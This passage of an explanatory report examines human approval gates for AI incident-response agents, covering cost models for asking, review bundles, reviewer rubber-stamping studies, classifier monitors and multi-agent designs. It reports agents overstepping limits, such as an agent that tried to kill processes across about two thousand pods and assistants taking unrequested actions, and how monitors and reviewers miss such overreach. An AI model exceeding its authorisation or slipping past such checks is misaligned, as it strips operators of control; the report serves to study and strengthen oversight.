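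After fine-tuning on worked calculations, one of the models made nearly perfect decisions when it was given the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it made one up and was right about 84% of the time. Getting a trustworthy probability is evidently harder than doing the arithmetic, which an ordinary program can handle.

*PACE-LM* (2023) proposed a way to estimate confidence in GPT-4's root-cause analyses of cloud incidents. Bilal and colleagues caution that such results apply only to the incidents tested, and that good calibration is not enough to authorize acting on an unsupported diagnosis.

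*Earning the Right to Act*, from the online legal-services company LegalZoom, describes an incident agent whose confidence determines how it presents a finding, but not whether it may act. With high confidence, the agent posts a fix. With medium confidence, it posts a draft code change marked as speculative, and with low confidence, it posts what it found, what it doesn't know and what to check next. An overconfident agent can still mislead an engineer, but its confidence doesn't give it permission to change anything.

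### A rule for when to ask

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration and not a rule that any company is known to use. Let

- p be the chance that the action is harmful,
- q be the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action,
- L be the loss if a harmful action runs,
- c be the cost of the reviewer's attention,
- d be the cost of the outage per minute, and
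- t be the wait for an answer in minutes.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p·L. If it asks, the reviewer stops a fraction q of the harmful actions, which leaves an expected loss of p·(1 − q)·L, but asking costs c + d·t. Asking is cheaper when

p·q·L > c + d·t.

Suppose attention costs $20, the outage costs $100 per minute and an answer takes eight minutes. Asking then costs $20 + $100 × 8 = $820. With q at 0.6, four actions in the online shop compare as follows.

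| Action | p | L | Benefit of asking, p·q·L | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a checkout process | 2% | $2,000 | $24 | Act |
| Shift traffic at night | 5% | $5,000 | $150 | Act |
| Shift traffic at the regional peak | 5% | $50,000 | $1,500 | Ask |
| Delete a database volume | 0.5% | $5 million | $15,000 | Ask |

Deleting the volume is the least likely of the four actions to cause harm, but it has by far the strongest case for requiring approval because the loss would be so large. A fixed list with a single entry for traffic shifts would lead to the wrong approval decision for one of the two shifts.

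The restart does not need approval, since even a perfect reviewer would raise the benefit of asking to only $40. The margin is narrower for the peak traffic shift. If q falls from 0.6 to 0.3, for instance because reviewers get used to clicking "approve", the benefit of asking drops to $750 and acting alone becomes cheaper. For the deletion, acting alone becomes cheaper only if q falls below about 0.033.

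The rule gives an agent more freedom when its reviewer is poor. This strange result arises because the rule compares only acting with approval and acting without it, which presumes that the action is worth doing. Even with a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes, deleting the volume still has an expected loss of $10,000. If the purpose is to free some disk space, the best choice is probably to refuse and find the space elsewhere.

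Errors in p, the estimated probability of harm, can be expensive. Suppose the agent estimates the risk of the peak traffic shift at 1% when it is really 5%. The benefit of asking then appears to be $300, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent acts alone at an expected loss of $2,500. Asking would have had an expected cost of $1,820, including the harmful shifts that the reviewer missed. The error therefore costs an average of $680 each time.

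For the deletion, estimating p at 0.01% when it is really 0.5% also makes acting alone look cheaper, and that error costs over $14,000 each time. Skipping approval is justified only if p is below 0.027%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 11,000 deletions without a mistake. No company is likely to have that record, so the deletion belongs on a fixed list of actions that always need a person's approval.

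The cost of waiting also varies. During routine maintenance there is no outage, so d is zero and asking costs only $20, slightly less than the $24 benefit for the restart. An agent could therefore reasonably restart a process by itself during an outage but ask first during routine maintenance.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is now the stronger model's chance of success and γ is the cost of handing over. The stronger model does the task itself, whereas the reviewer in the illustration only accepts or rejects a proposal. The paper also proves a limit on the extra cost of bad decisions, which depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate of its chance of success is. It concludes that improving this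 estimate matters more than refining the decision rule.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose the checkout is slow at its busiest hour, when the company requires an engineer to approve a rollback. The procedure has to ensure that the change the engineer approves is the one that runs.

At 14:12 the agent proposes returning the checkout from version 2.8 to version 2.7 in one named region, but it can't make the change itself. LegalZoom hides its write tools from the model and gives it only a tool for proposing changes, because a model with a direct write tool could bypass the approval. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds the same separation into a general system for running agents, in which the model proposes an action and the surrounding program authorises and executes it.

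The agent should propose an action as structured data, not as a free-form command. In DevToCash's tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Gates for DevOps AI Agents* (2026), the agent can choose only to restart, roll back or change the number of running copies. A separate program holds the credentials to carry out these actions and never communicates with the model.

An engineer who is asked to approve an action needs to see what it would do. A program should compute the difference between the current and proposed states from the live system, because the agent's own description may repeat an error in its diagnosis. A dry run, which simulates the action without changing anything, can show this difference. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system that agents use at Google to support dry runs, partly so that reviewers can see an action's likely blast radius beforehand.

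Bilal and colleagues specify the whole package as a review bundle, which they write as

(Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E)).

A canary is a small part of the system that receives a change first, so that a fault affects few users. The bundle for the checkout might contain the following.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The proposed change | Version 2.8 to version 2.7 |
| Pre | Conditions that must hold first | No configuration change in progress; 2.7 works with the current database |
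| Checks | Results of required tests | Policy allows the rollback; the dry run succeeded |
| Canary | Plan for a staged rollout | 5% of servers for three minutes, then the rest |
| Rollback | When and how to undo the change | Return to 2.8 if errors exceed 1% |
| Ptrs(E) | Links to evidence in the agent's record | Response times for the two versions; the 14:00 release |

The engineer reviews this bundle instead of a long chat transcript, and the company can archive and replay it. The bundle also gives the engineer specific things to disagree with. If the evidence shows that servers still running 2.7 are slow too, the rollback is unlikely to help, however well the agent has argued for it. But Bilal and colleagues add that a bundle doesn't guarantee a good decision.

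Only certain people should be able to approve actions. In Azure SRE Agent, only administrators can approve actions in Review mode, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. LegalZoom accepts approval only from members of an authorised group, and only in the chat thread that contains the proposal. A stricter rule requires the approver to be someone other than the proposer. LegalZoom found this rule hard to apply with few engineers on call, so it treats it as adjustable.

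An approval should cover only the proposed change, and only for a short time. DevToCash attaches a cryptographically signed token to each request. The token specifies the exact action, works once and expires after 300 seconds, so an approval to restart the checkout service can't authorise deleting its database or another restart next week.

The right expiry time depends on how quickly people respond. In this design, the 300-second limit starts when the program creates the request, so an engineer who answers after eight minutes would be approving an expired request. Google's engineers typically have a target of five minutes just to acknowledge an alert. A company could allow more time for an answer, then start a second, shorter limit when the engineer approves.

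Before a change is executed, a program checks the system again. LegalZoom's program compares the current record with the values the proposal was based on and rejects the change if they differ. Suppose a colleague releases version 2.9 with a fix at 14:16 and the engineer approves the rollback at 14:18. The proposal was based on version 2.8, so the rollback doesn't run and the fix stays in place.

That comparison detects only changes in the values it reads. If someone starts a configuration change at 14:17, the version number is still 2.8, so the rollback would go ahead during the change. The program should therefore also recheck the bundle's preconditions immediately before it acts.

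### When nobody answers

An approval request sent at 3 a.m. may get no reply, so the company has to decide in advance what happens in that case. The safest default is not to run the action. Jin and colleagues call for this "fail-closed" behaviour for irreversible effects. Once the request has expired, an engineer who finds it in the morning can't approve it by accident.

Cancelling the action leaves the outage in place, so the request should go to someone else. The rule gives a rough idea of how long this is worth doing. Time already spent waiting is lost either way, and what matters is how much longer an answer will take. For the peak traffic shift, asking is worthwhile if the answer will arrive within

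(1,500 − 20) / 100 = 14.8 minutes.

If the first engineer does not respond but a second can answer within five minutes, paging the second is better than acting alone.

For the database volume, the same calculation gives about two and a half hours. If nobody will be available for five hours, an agent following the rule would delete the volume immediately. This is absurd, and the calculation again omits the option of leaving the volume alone. A company might let an agent take a reversible action when no one answers, but it should never treat silence as permission for an irreversible one.

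While it waits for approval, the agent can keep gathering evidence or take a smaller action that needs no approval, such as restarting a process. In the procedure Bilal and colleagues propose, an agent whose action fails a gate suggests safer alternatives and escalates with its evidence. Google's AI Operator posts its whole investigation to the incident page when it hands over, so the engineer doesn't have to start again. If the work isn't urgent, the agent can pause, send a message and resume after approval.

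LegalZoom's incident agent runs read-only by default when it works autonomously, rather than relying on approvals. The company reasoned that its incident process could not reliably get an approval request to someone when it was needed. Its support agents, by contrast, can propose changes to customer records. Read-only access prevents the incident agent from making an unapproved change, but someone else has to carry out every mitigation.

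### Approving an action, a plan or a policy

A person who approves each action separately sees the latest state of the system every time, but the delays add up. If a mitigation has five steps and each approval costs $820, the approvals cost $4,100 in total, which includes the cost of 40 minutes of outage.

Approving the whole plan, as in Google's L2, costs $820 if the review takes no longer. But later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones. The plan for the checkout could state that the agent will roll back 5% of the servers, compare response times after three minutes, and continue only if they improve. If they don't, the approval should end. In the simulated outage at Google, the engineer's approval of a restart did not cover the code change that the agent wrote after the restart failed, so that change needed its own review.

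People can also approve a policy before any incident. For example, they might let the agent roll back the checkout by itself if the release is less than an hour old, response time has at least doubled, no configuration change is in progress and the agent has not already rolled back that day. Nobody has to wake up to approve the rollback, so t is zero. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect oversight of AI-written software to move in this direction, with engineers reviewing designs, intentions and policies because they can't read every line of code.

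Azure SRE Agent's run modes determine whether the agent needs a person's approval to act. Microsoft suggests Autonomous mode for incidents in test environments and Review mode for security alerts. A mode applies to a trigger, not to individual actions, so a customer who wants the agent to restart a test database without approval, but never delete it, would need a further control such as narrower permissions.

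Approving actions by policy takes little work per incident, but a mistake in the policy repeats whenever its conditions are met. Suppose a company wrongly adds peak traffic shifts to the policy and the agent makes a hundred of them. With the earlier figures, the expected loss is $250,000, compared with $182,000 if a person had reviewed each one. Whoever writes the policy also has to foresee circumstances that an engineer looking at the live system might notice. A policy is therefore most suitable for frequent, reversible actions whose dangerous conditions are well known and can be checked by a program.

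## What human approvers catch and what they miss

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects the harmful actions. The earlier calculation of when an agent should ask assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of them. In experiments, people have caught from about 5% to over 90% of a machine's mistakes, depending on who they were, what they saw and how many requests they had already answered.

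Reviewers can rubber-stamp a request, approving it without really examining it, as when a half-asleep engineer approves a checkout rollback. A common cause is approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many requests. Even a reviewer who reads everything can show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. For example, an engineer might see that servers on the old version are slow too, but still approve the rollback because the agent's explanation is persuasive.

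### Permission requests from coding agents

Most of the measurements concern coding agents, which write software and ask the developer before running certain commands. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. It later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of commands. Comparing plans with commands is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command. The two rates would differ even if they reviewed both equally carefully, though, because people can reject a harmless plan when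 they prefer another approach.

Many users turn off approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching is reasonable for code edits, which developers can usually undo, but an interruption may come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database volume.

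Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate among the other respondents was 67%, which was not significantly different. The survey asked about seven types of action, including changes to production configurations and destructive commands.

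Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven action types. These results are self-reported, and the survey can't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

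### Experiments that plant mistakes

To measure how often people catch bad actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

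In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a different test with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven, spending an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They may have been judging whether an action seemed useful or harmless, rather than whether anyone had asked for it.

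Several differences could explain why one group caught 60% and the other 14%. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones. In this respect their task is closer to an on-call engineer's, who would see about nineteen good proposals for every bad one from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

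However, Anthropic's testers had little to lose because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. An engineer whose own checkout service is failing has more reason to look closely before approving an action. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and used the test results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check.

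Results from other fields also suggest that training and stakes matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks in about 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the general public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made an estimate from tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong AI output overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the share among wrong outputs must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger, which is a concern when people approve changes during an outage.

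| Reviewers | Mistake to catch | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Paid software testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command in a coding session | 86% |
| People outside software (Yan) | Seven unrequested actions out of 18 | 40% |
| General public (*What is Human in Judgment?*) | Wrong advice on an easy task | 18% |
| Military cadets (*What is Human in Judgment?*) | Wrong advice on an easy task | 8% |

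If an on-call engineer caught only 13.6% of harmful proposals, it would no longer be worth asking for approval of the peak traffic shift under the approval rule, but it would still be worth asking before deleting the database volume.

### Engineers reviewing an agent's diagnosis

The evidence on incident response is much thinner and comes mostly from interviews, small deployments and individual accounts. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Six on-call engineers at one company assessed the agent. The paper reports that engineers verify each command before running it, which is encouraging, but they were judging their own organisation's tool, and what people say in an interview can differ from what they do during an overnight incident.

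Security analysts do similar work when they decide whether an alert is a real attack. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a deployment in which an agent drafted verdicts for analysts to review. The agent labeled the activity malicious on seven tickets that analysts closed as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the agent, and the analyst caught it. In that case, the alert included a background link about a piece of malware, and the agent reported that malware as present on the machine, although it had found no matching activity there.

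A count of disagreements can't show what share of an agent's errors analysts catch, because it leaves out the most dangerous cases, in which the agent is wrong and the analyst agrees. Over-reliance on language models was one of the central concerns of the 25 security operations practitioners questioned for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

*Can Claude Fix Itself?* by Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude available at Anthropic, shows how convincing a wrong diagnosis can be. Claude's servers store intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to recompute them. When the servers lose this cache, they repeat a lot of work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling at the moment errors appear. Each time Palcuie asks Claude about such a graph, it concludes that demand has risen and recommends adding servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. A written note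 about the cache helps with this fault, but he expects the model to keep confusing correlation with causation in other situations.

A lost cache looks like extra demand on the graph, so a reviewer who doesn't already know this won't catch the mistake by reading the graph more carefully. Palcuie expects a new team member to accept the capacity explanation immediately.

In another of Palcuie's examples, from one New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of server errors to about 200 accounts, each sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period and concluded that the cause was fraud. Palcuie would have filed an ordinary bug report. A reviewer who rejects every surprising diagnosis would therefore lose valuable findings like this one. These are one engineer's examples, so they do not give an error rate.

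### Practice, and who answers the page

Palcuie recognises a lost cache because he has handled many of these outages. Human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes such experience harder to get, because it takes over routine work but leaves people responsible for abnormal situations (recounted in Kalache, 2026, *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*). They face harder problems with less practice, so they need more training than before.

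Suppose five engineers share 100 incidents a year, or 20 each. If agents resolve 90, each engineer handles two, and those are the ones the agents could not solve. Engineers who join an incident only after the AI has been working on it can also lose its context, according to the training company Uptime Labs (InfoQ, 2026).

Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take longer to fix, but he offers no data for this yet. Palcuie is also worried, and asks what an engineer learns from approving a successful rollback that Claude suggested. If engineers learn very little this way, they will gradually become worse at catching the agent's mistakes.

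Boris Tane, who is building a company around automated operations, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that agents should investigate every alert, fix what they can and page an engineer only when they are stuck. He says companies set alert thresholds to protect scarce human attention. Agents' attention is less scarce, so they could also examine weak signals, such as a 3% increase in response time, that nobody would wake an engineer for.

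In one proposed two-week trial, an agent posts its analysis of a noisy alert before any engineer looks at it, and the team counts how often an engineer concludes anything that the agent did not. This order favours the agent, because an engineer who has just read a plausible explanation is more likely to agree with it. The trial would be fairer if engineers wrote down their own conclusions first, at least for a sample of alerts.

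Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, doubts that an agent will always call for help in time. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about a complex one in which the agent attempts a repair, makes matters worse and keeps trying. The engineers who eventually join would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done, perhaps while it is still making changes. He also expects more capable models to be harder to predict.

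Hochstein's argument is a forecast, but there is evidence for part of it. Kaddour and colleagues measured overconfidence in coding agents, and an overconfident agent is a poor judge of when it is stuck. A fixed limit on repair attempts would help because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Anthropic's teams already use Claude as a first responder for some work. The company's *Claude on call* describes its use by the team that runs the systems for testing and releasing code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and its fixes are most often code changes for an engineer to review. Palcuie says no when people ask whether Claude really fixes Anthropic's incidents. The two accounts are compatible because an agent can be the first to investigate an incident without having the authority to fix it.

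Leaving the final approval to a person assumes that the person understands the system. In the podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), Nawaz Dhandala of the monitoring company OneUptime said he would put an agent on call but keep a person in the loop for production. According to the show notes, his 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. to approve a change to that code may have little basis for rejecting it.

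According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's answer is to move people from handling individual incidents to overseeing designs and policies, and to let go of manual skills that don't scale. This would spare engineers many rushed decisions, but it doesn't eliminate automation bias. If an engineer unthinkingly confirms a wrong entry in the software's list of mitigations, the error enters the golden data that Google uses to evaluate its agents.

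Writing policies in advance can also fail. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. This is weak evidence about Google's engineers, who are far more expert than these participants, but it does show that people who are free to set policy may put off deciding.

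Tane, Palcuie and Google all want agents to investigate before people do. They disagree about who should handle the cases agents get wrong. Google's position is convincing for routine mitigations, but not for the novel incidents its L3 agents still leave to people.

### Which remedies are likely to help

Anthropic's experiment suggests that reducing fatigue by sending fewer requests would have limited benefit, since testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, a model allowed the safest actions for a third group, leaving them ten requests to review instead of 18. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who saw all 18, so there was no sign that fewer requests made them more careful. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

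Choosing what to ask approvers may matter more than asking them less often. Users often push back on plans, and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers surveyed for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted help with triage but wanted people to control write access to production. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what would change, were less likely to approve changes to production configurations without close review. That supports showing reviewers a computed diff, though the survey can't establish that diffs caused the extra care.

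*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's recommendations out of fatigue, not preference. Microsoft advises teams to let an agent act alone in the kinds of incident where they always approve its recommendations, but those approvals aren't evidence that the agent was right if nobody thought about them.

Before relying on its reviewers' record, a team could test them by occasionally planting a wrong proposal that the gate will not execute even if they approve it. With about 100 planted proposals, the team could measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points. A small team would need a long time to collect that many, but even ten would show whether its reviewers miss nearly everything.

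A more direct way to address automation bias is to show approvers the evidence against a proposal alongside the proposal itself. *JustDiag!* (2026) presents a diagnosis with its evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, but cautions that engineers could still trust a wrong answer too much. For Palcuie's outage, the most useful addition would have been a graph of how often the cache was working. An agent that overlooks the cache won't include that graph, so an ordinary program should attach a standard set of checks to every proposal.

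Another option is to ask reviewers for their own diagnosis before showing them the agent's, though this takes time. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own answers first and still sometimes abandoned correct ones, so this reduces the problem at best.

Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control and simulation to keep skills from decaying. Kalache points to airline captains in the United States, who must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, including emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. He works at Rootly, which has partnered with Uptime Labs on incident simulations, and he relies on a comparison with aviation rather than measured results from on-call teams. His argument is still plausible. A drill in which the agent gives a wrong diagnosis would let engineers practise checking diagnoses as well as repairing systems.

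The last remedy is to have a second model review each action. Anthropic's classifier, which does this, blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. People blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have caught 943. People's catch rate on those missed commands was about 5%, lower than their overall rate of 13.6%, so a company should not treat a person behind an automated check as an independent layer of protection.

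Real mistakes are harder for a model to catch than planted ones. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave its classifier 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

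*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found much worse results when the user's request was unclear, such as a request to delete old experiment files that didn't say whose. The automated checkers in three widely used coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. As the title indicates, the checks improve when the scope is explicit. A request such as "fix the checkout" is also vague, so an operations agent's instructions should state which services it may change.

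A second model can prevent serious damage. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. The classifier is less suited to finding a wrong diagnosis, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning or the data the agent read, either of which could mislead it. If an agent misdiagnosed a cache failure and tried to add servers, the classifier would probably allow it, since adding servers is neither destructive nor unauthorised. A model that checks diagnoses would need its own access to live data.

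Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers performed poorly. This makes sense if the reviewer knows the system and has time to examine the change. But the experiment gives little reason to expect a reviewer who has already approved fifty other changes to catch much.

### The EU's oversight duty

Some of these systems will fall under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

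The duty would cover an operations agent intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, so an agent that restarts an online shop's checkout would normally not qualify. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of the duty to 2 December 2027. The Act does not set a minimum catch rate, so providers and the companies that use their agents will need their own way to show that oversight works.

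## How work is divided among agents

Several agents may have worked on a proposal before it reaches an engineer for approval. One may have read the logs, another chosen the rollback, and a third checked that choice. Companies divide this work in different ways, and each way prevents some mistakes and makes others more likely.

### One request through MOYA

MontyCloud, a company that automates cloud management, built a framework called MOYA with researchers at IIIT Hyderabad, an Indian university. The company had started with a single RAG pipeline, in which one retrieval engine supplied one language model. *Engineering LLM Powered Multi-agent Framework for Autonomous CloudOps* (Parthasarathy, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that led the company to give it up. As MontyCloud added features, the pipeline had to combine more data in more formats, and its answers became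 incomplete or included invented details. It also needed more and more labelled examples to match each question to the right function, because the functions overlapped. Updates were slow because a change in one place could break something elsewhere, and the design tied the company to one vendor's models.

Only some of these problems concern answer quality. The rest are the usual reasons for splitting any large program into modules, and a single agent with well-separated tools might have solved several of them.

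Suppose a manager at the online shop asks MOYA what has happened recently in the company's cloud account. The request takes the following path:

1. The request handler checks and parses the question, then passes it to the orchestrator, which routes information between the other components.
2. The language-model processor interprets the question and prepares it for them.
3. The agent selector, a machine-learning classifier, sorts the question into a category and picks the notification agent.
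4. The registry supplies that agent's current address, access token, permissions and instructions.
5. The lifecycle manager starts the agent, which fetches the user's unread notifications and summarises them. The manager collects the summary and shuts the agent down.
6. The language-model processor puts the answer into the format that the user asked for.
7. Guardrails, which combine machine-learning models with fixed checks, screen the answer. If they flag it, the user gets a default reply instead.

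Every question follows much the same route, but the agent the selector picks and the text the models write vary. Developers can add an agent while the system is running by adding an entry to the registry. Parthasarathy and colleagues wanted this flexibility, so they decided against LangGraph, a library in which designers lay out the steps as a graph beforehand. Each customer would have needed a separate graph. They also rejected AutoGen and CrewAI, which let agents decide at run time how to proceed, because these were hard to adapt to MontyCloud's own data.

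MOYA normally sends a question to one agent. Its report agent can call on others, but Parthasarathy and colleagues leave combining simultaneous answers from several agents to future work. MOYA would therefore be poorly suited to a question that needs more than one agent's answer, such as whether the release or the database slowed the checkout. The six agents the researchers tested retrieve documents, summarise data or write reports, so a mistake gives the user a wrong answer but doesn't change the infrastructure.

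### What other arrangements make predictable

Other companies fix different parts of the work in advance.

| Arrangement | Fixed in advance | Decided during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | The steps and their order | What each step finds |
| State machine | The stages, and which agent can move work between them | Whether work moves forward or goes to a person |
| Lead agent with investigators | The lead agent's tools and limits | How many investigators to start, and what each looks for |
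| Dispatcher | One separate session for each ticket | Almost everything inside the session |

LegalZoom's incident agent follows a fixed sequence. It matches the alert against known patterns, collects traces, logs and other evidence in parallel, classifies the incident, and reassesses it when new information arrives. The company's first version guessed a category from the symptoms alone. According to LegalZoom, the new one must collect all the evidence before it classifies anything. This prevents hasty guesses, but even obvious incidents must go through full evidence collection.

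LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (September 2026) describes a system of three agents that communicate through tickets in Jira, a work-tracking program. The system is a state machine, which means work can be in only one of a few defined stages at a time, and anyone can see from the ticket which agent has it. The triage agent investigates an alert and, if it looks real, writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. A validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can rewrite the plan or reject it and pass the ticket to a person, and only its approval moves the ticket to "Ready For Development". The implementation agent then writes the code change and asks the engineer on call to review it.

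Arun Malik, who works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes a hierarchy that goes all the way to changing live equipment. In the system that Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, presents, an orchestration layer directs four agents:

- An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system is able to handle it.
- A planning agent identifies the likely cause and writes a plan that includes conditions for success and for stopping.
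- An execution agent locks the devices it needs, records their state and carries out the plan.
- A verification agent checks the devices' health, watches for a relapse and starts a rollback if the repair has failed.

The agents' messages arrive in order, and each agent has to acknowledge what it receives, so lost messages are noticed. If an agent doesn't respond in time, the orchestration layer calls a person. The system also saves each agent's progress at important decisions, so the agent doesn't have to start again after a brief failure.

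Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds without a person, in minutes rather than the hours people used to take. It acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and customers noticed none of these. These are among the strongest results reported for agents with write access. However, the paper gives no incident counts, and the 90% figure excludes unfamiliar faults. The 5% figure also excludes cases where the system was right to act but chose the wrong action.

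Google's AI Operator leaves more to the agent. When an alert arrives, the agent runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents. It selects whatever helps from a catalogue, such as a playbook, output from a monitoring tool or instructions for a particular mitigation. In complex cases, it starts sub-agents for deeper analysis. If its first mitigation fails, it repeats this process.

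Google's designers give the model as little text as possible at each step to save room in its context, the text it can take in at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say this keeps the agent from losing track or inventing facts. Nobody can predict how many sub-agents AI Operator will start, but a separate gateway controls which of its changes go ahead.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a dispatcher used by Amazon's Kiro team, which makes AI coding tools. The dispatcher is a program that watches the team's ticket queues and starts one agent session for each ticket. The lead agent in a session uses the strongest model available and gives routine searches to sub-agents on faster, cheaper models. When the evidence is ambiguous, the session sends the question to a "council" of models from three companies at the same time. If the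 models disagree, the agent gathers more evidence.

Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so most of its work is safe to run in parallel. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling midway. A diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem, and the engineer on call had to decide which to pursue. This is one incident that the team chose to publish, and Somarouthu doesn't say how often the diagnoses are right.

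A company can also divide work among agents by what each is allowed to do. *AOI* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an Observer that schedules the work, a Probe that can only read, and an Executor that makes changes subject to safety checks. If a misleading log entry leads the Probe to a wrong conclusion, the Probe still can't change anything. The system completed 94.2% of tasks in simulations and scenarios built from real logs. Bai and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that the gains came from specialised agents, scheduling and compressed memory together, so the 94.2% figure doesn't show how much the division into agents contributed.

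### How failures are classified

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the best-known classification of what goes wrong. Six expert annotators began with seven popular frameworks and over 200 tasks, and a later version of the study covers 1,642 recorded runs. It identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- **System design.** For example, agents repeat steps or lose the history of the conversation.
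- **Misalignment between agents.** For example, a conversation restarts and its progress is lost.
- **Verification.** An agent stops too early, or nobody properly checks the result.

Better models alone may not fix these problems. Cemri and colleagues redesigned one system in two ways, raising its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei et al., 2026) describes further failures that grow with the number of agents. In a "message storm", agents send each other so many messages that they use up their resources and the task fails. An agent can also keep delegating to new sub-agents, which delegate in turn, until the system reaches a limit.

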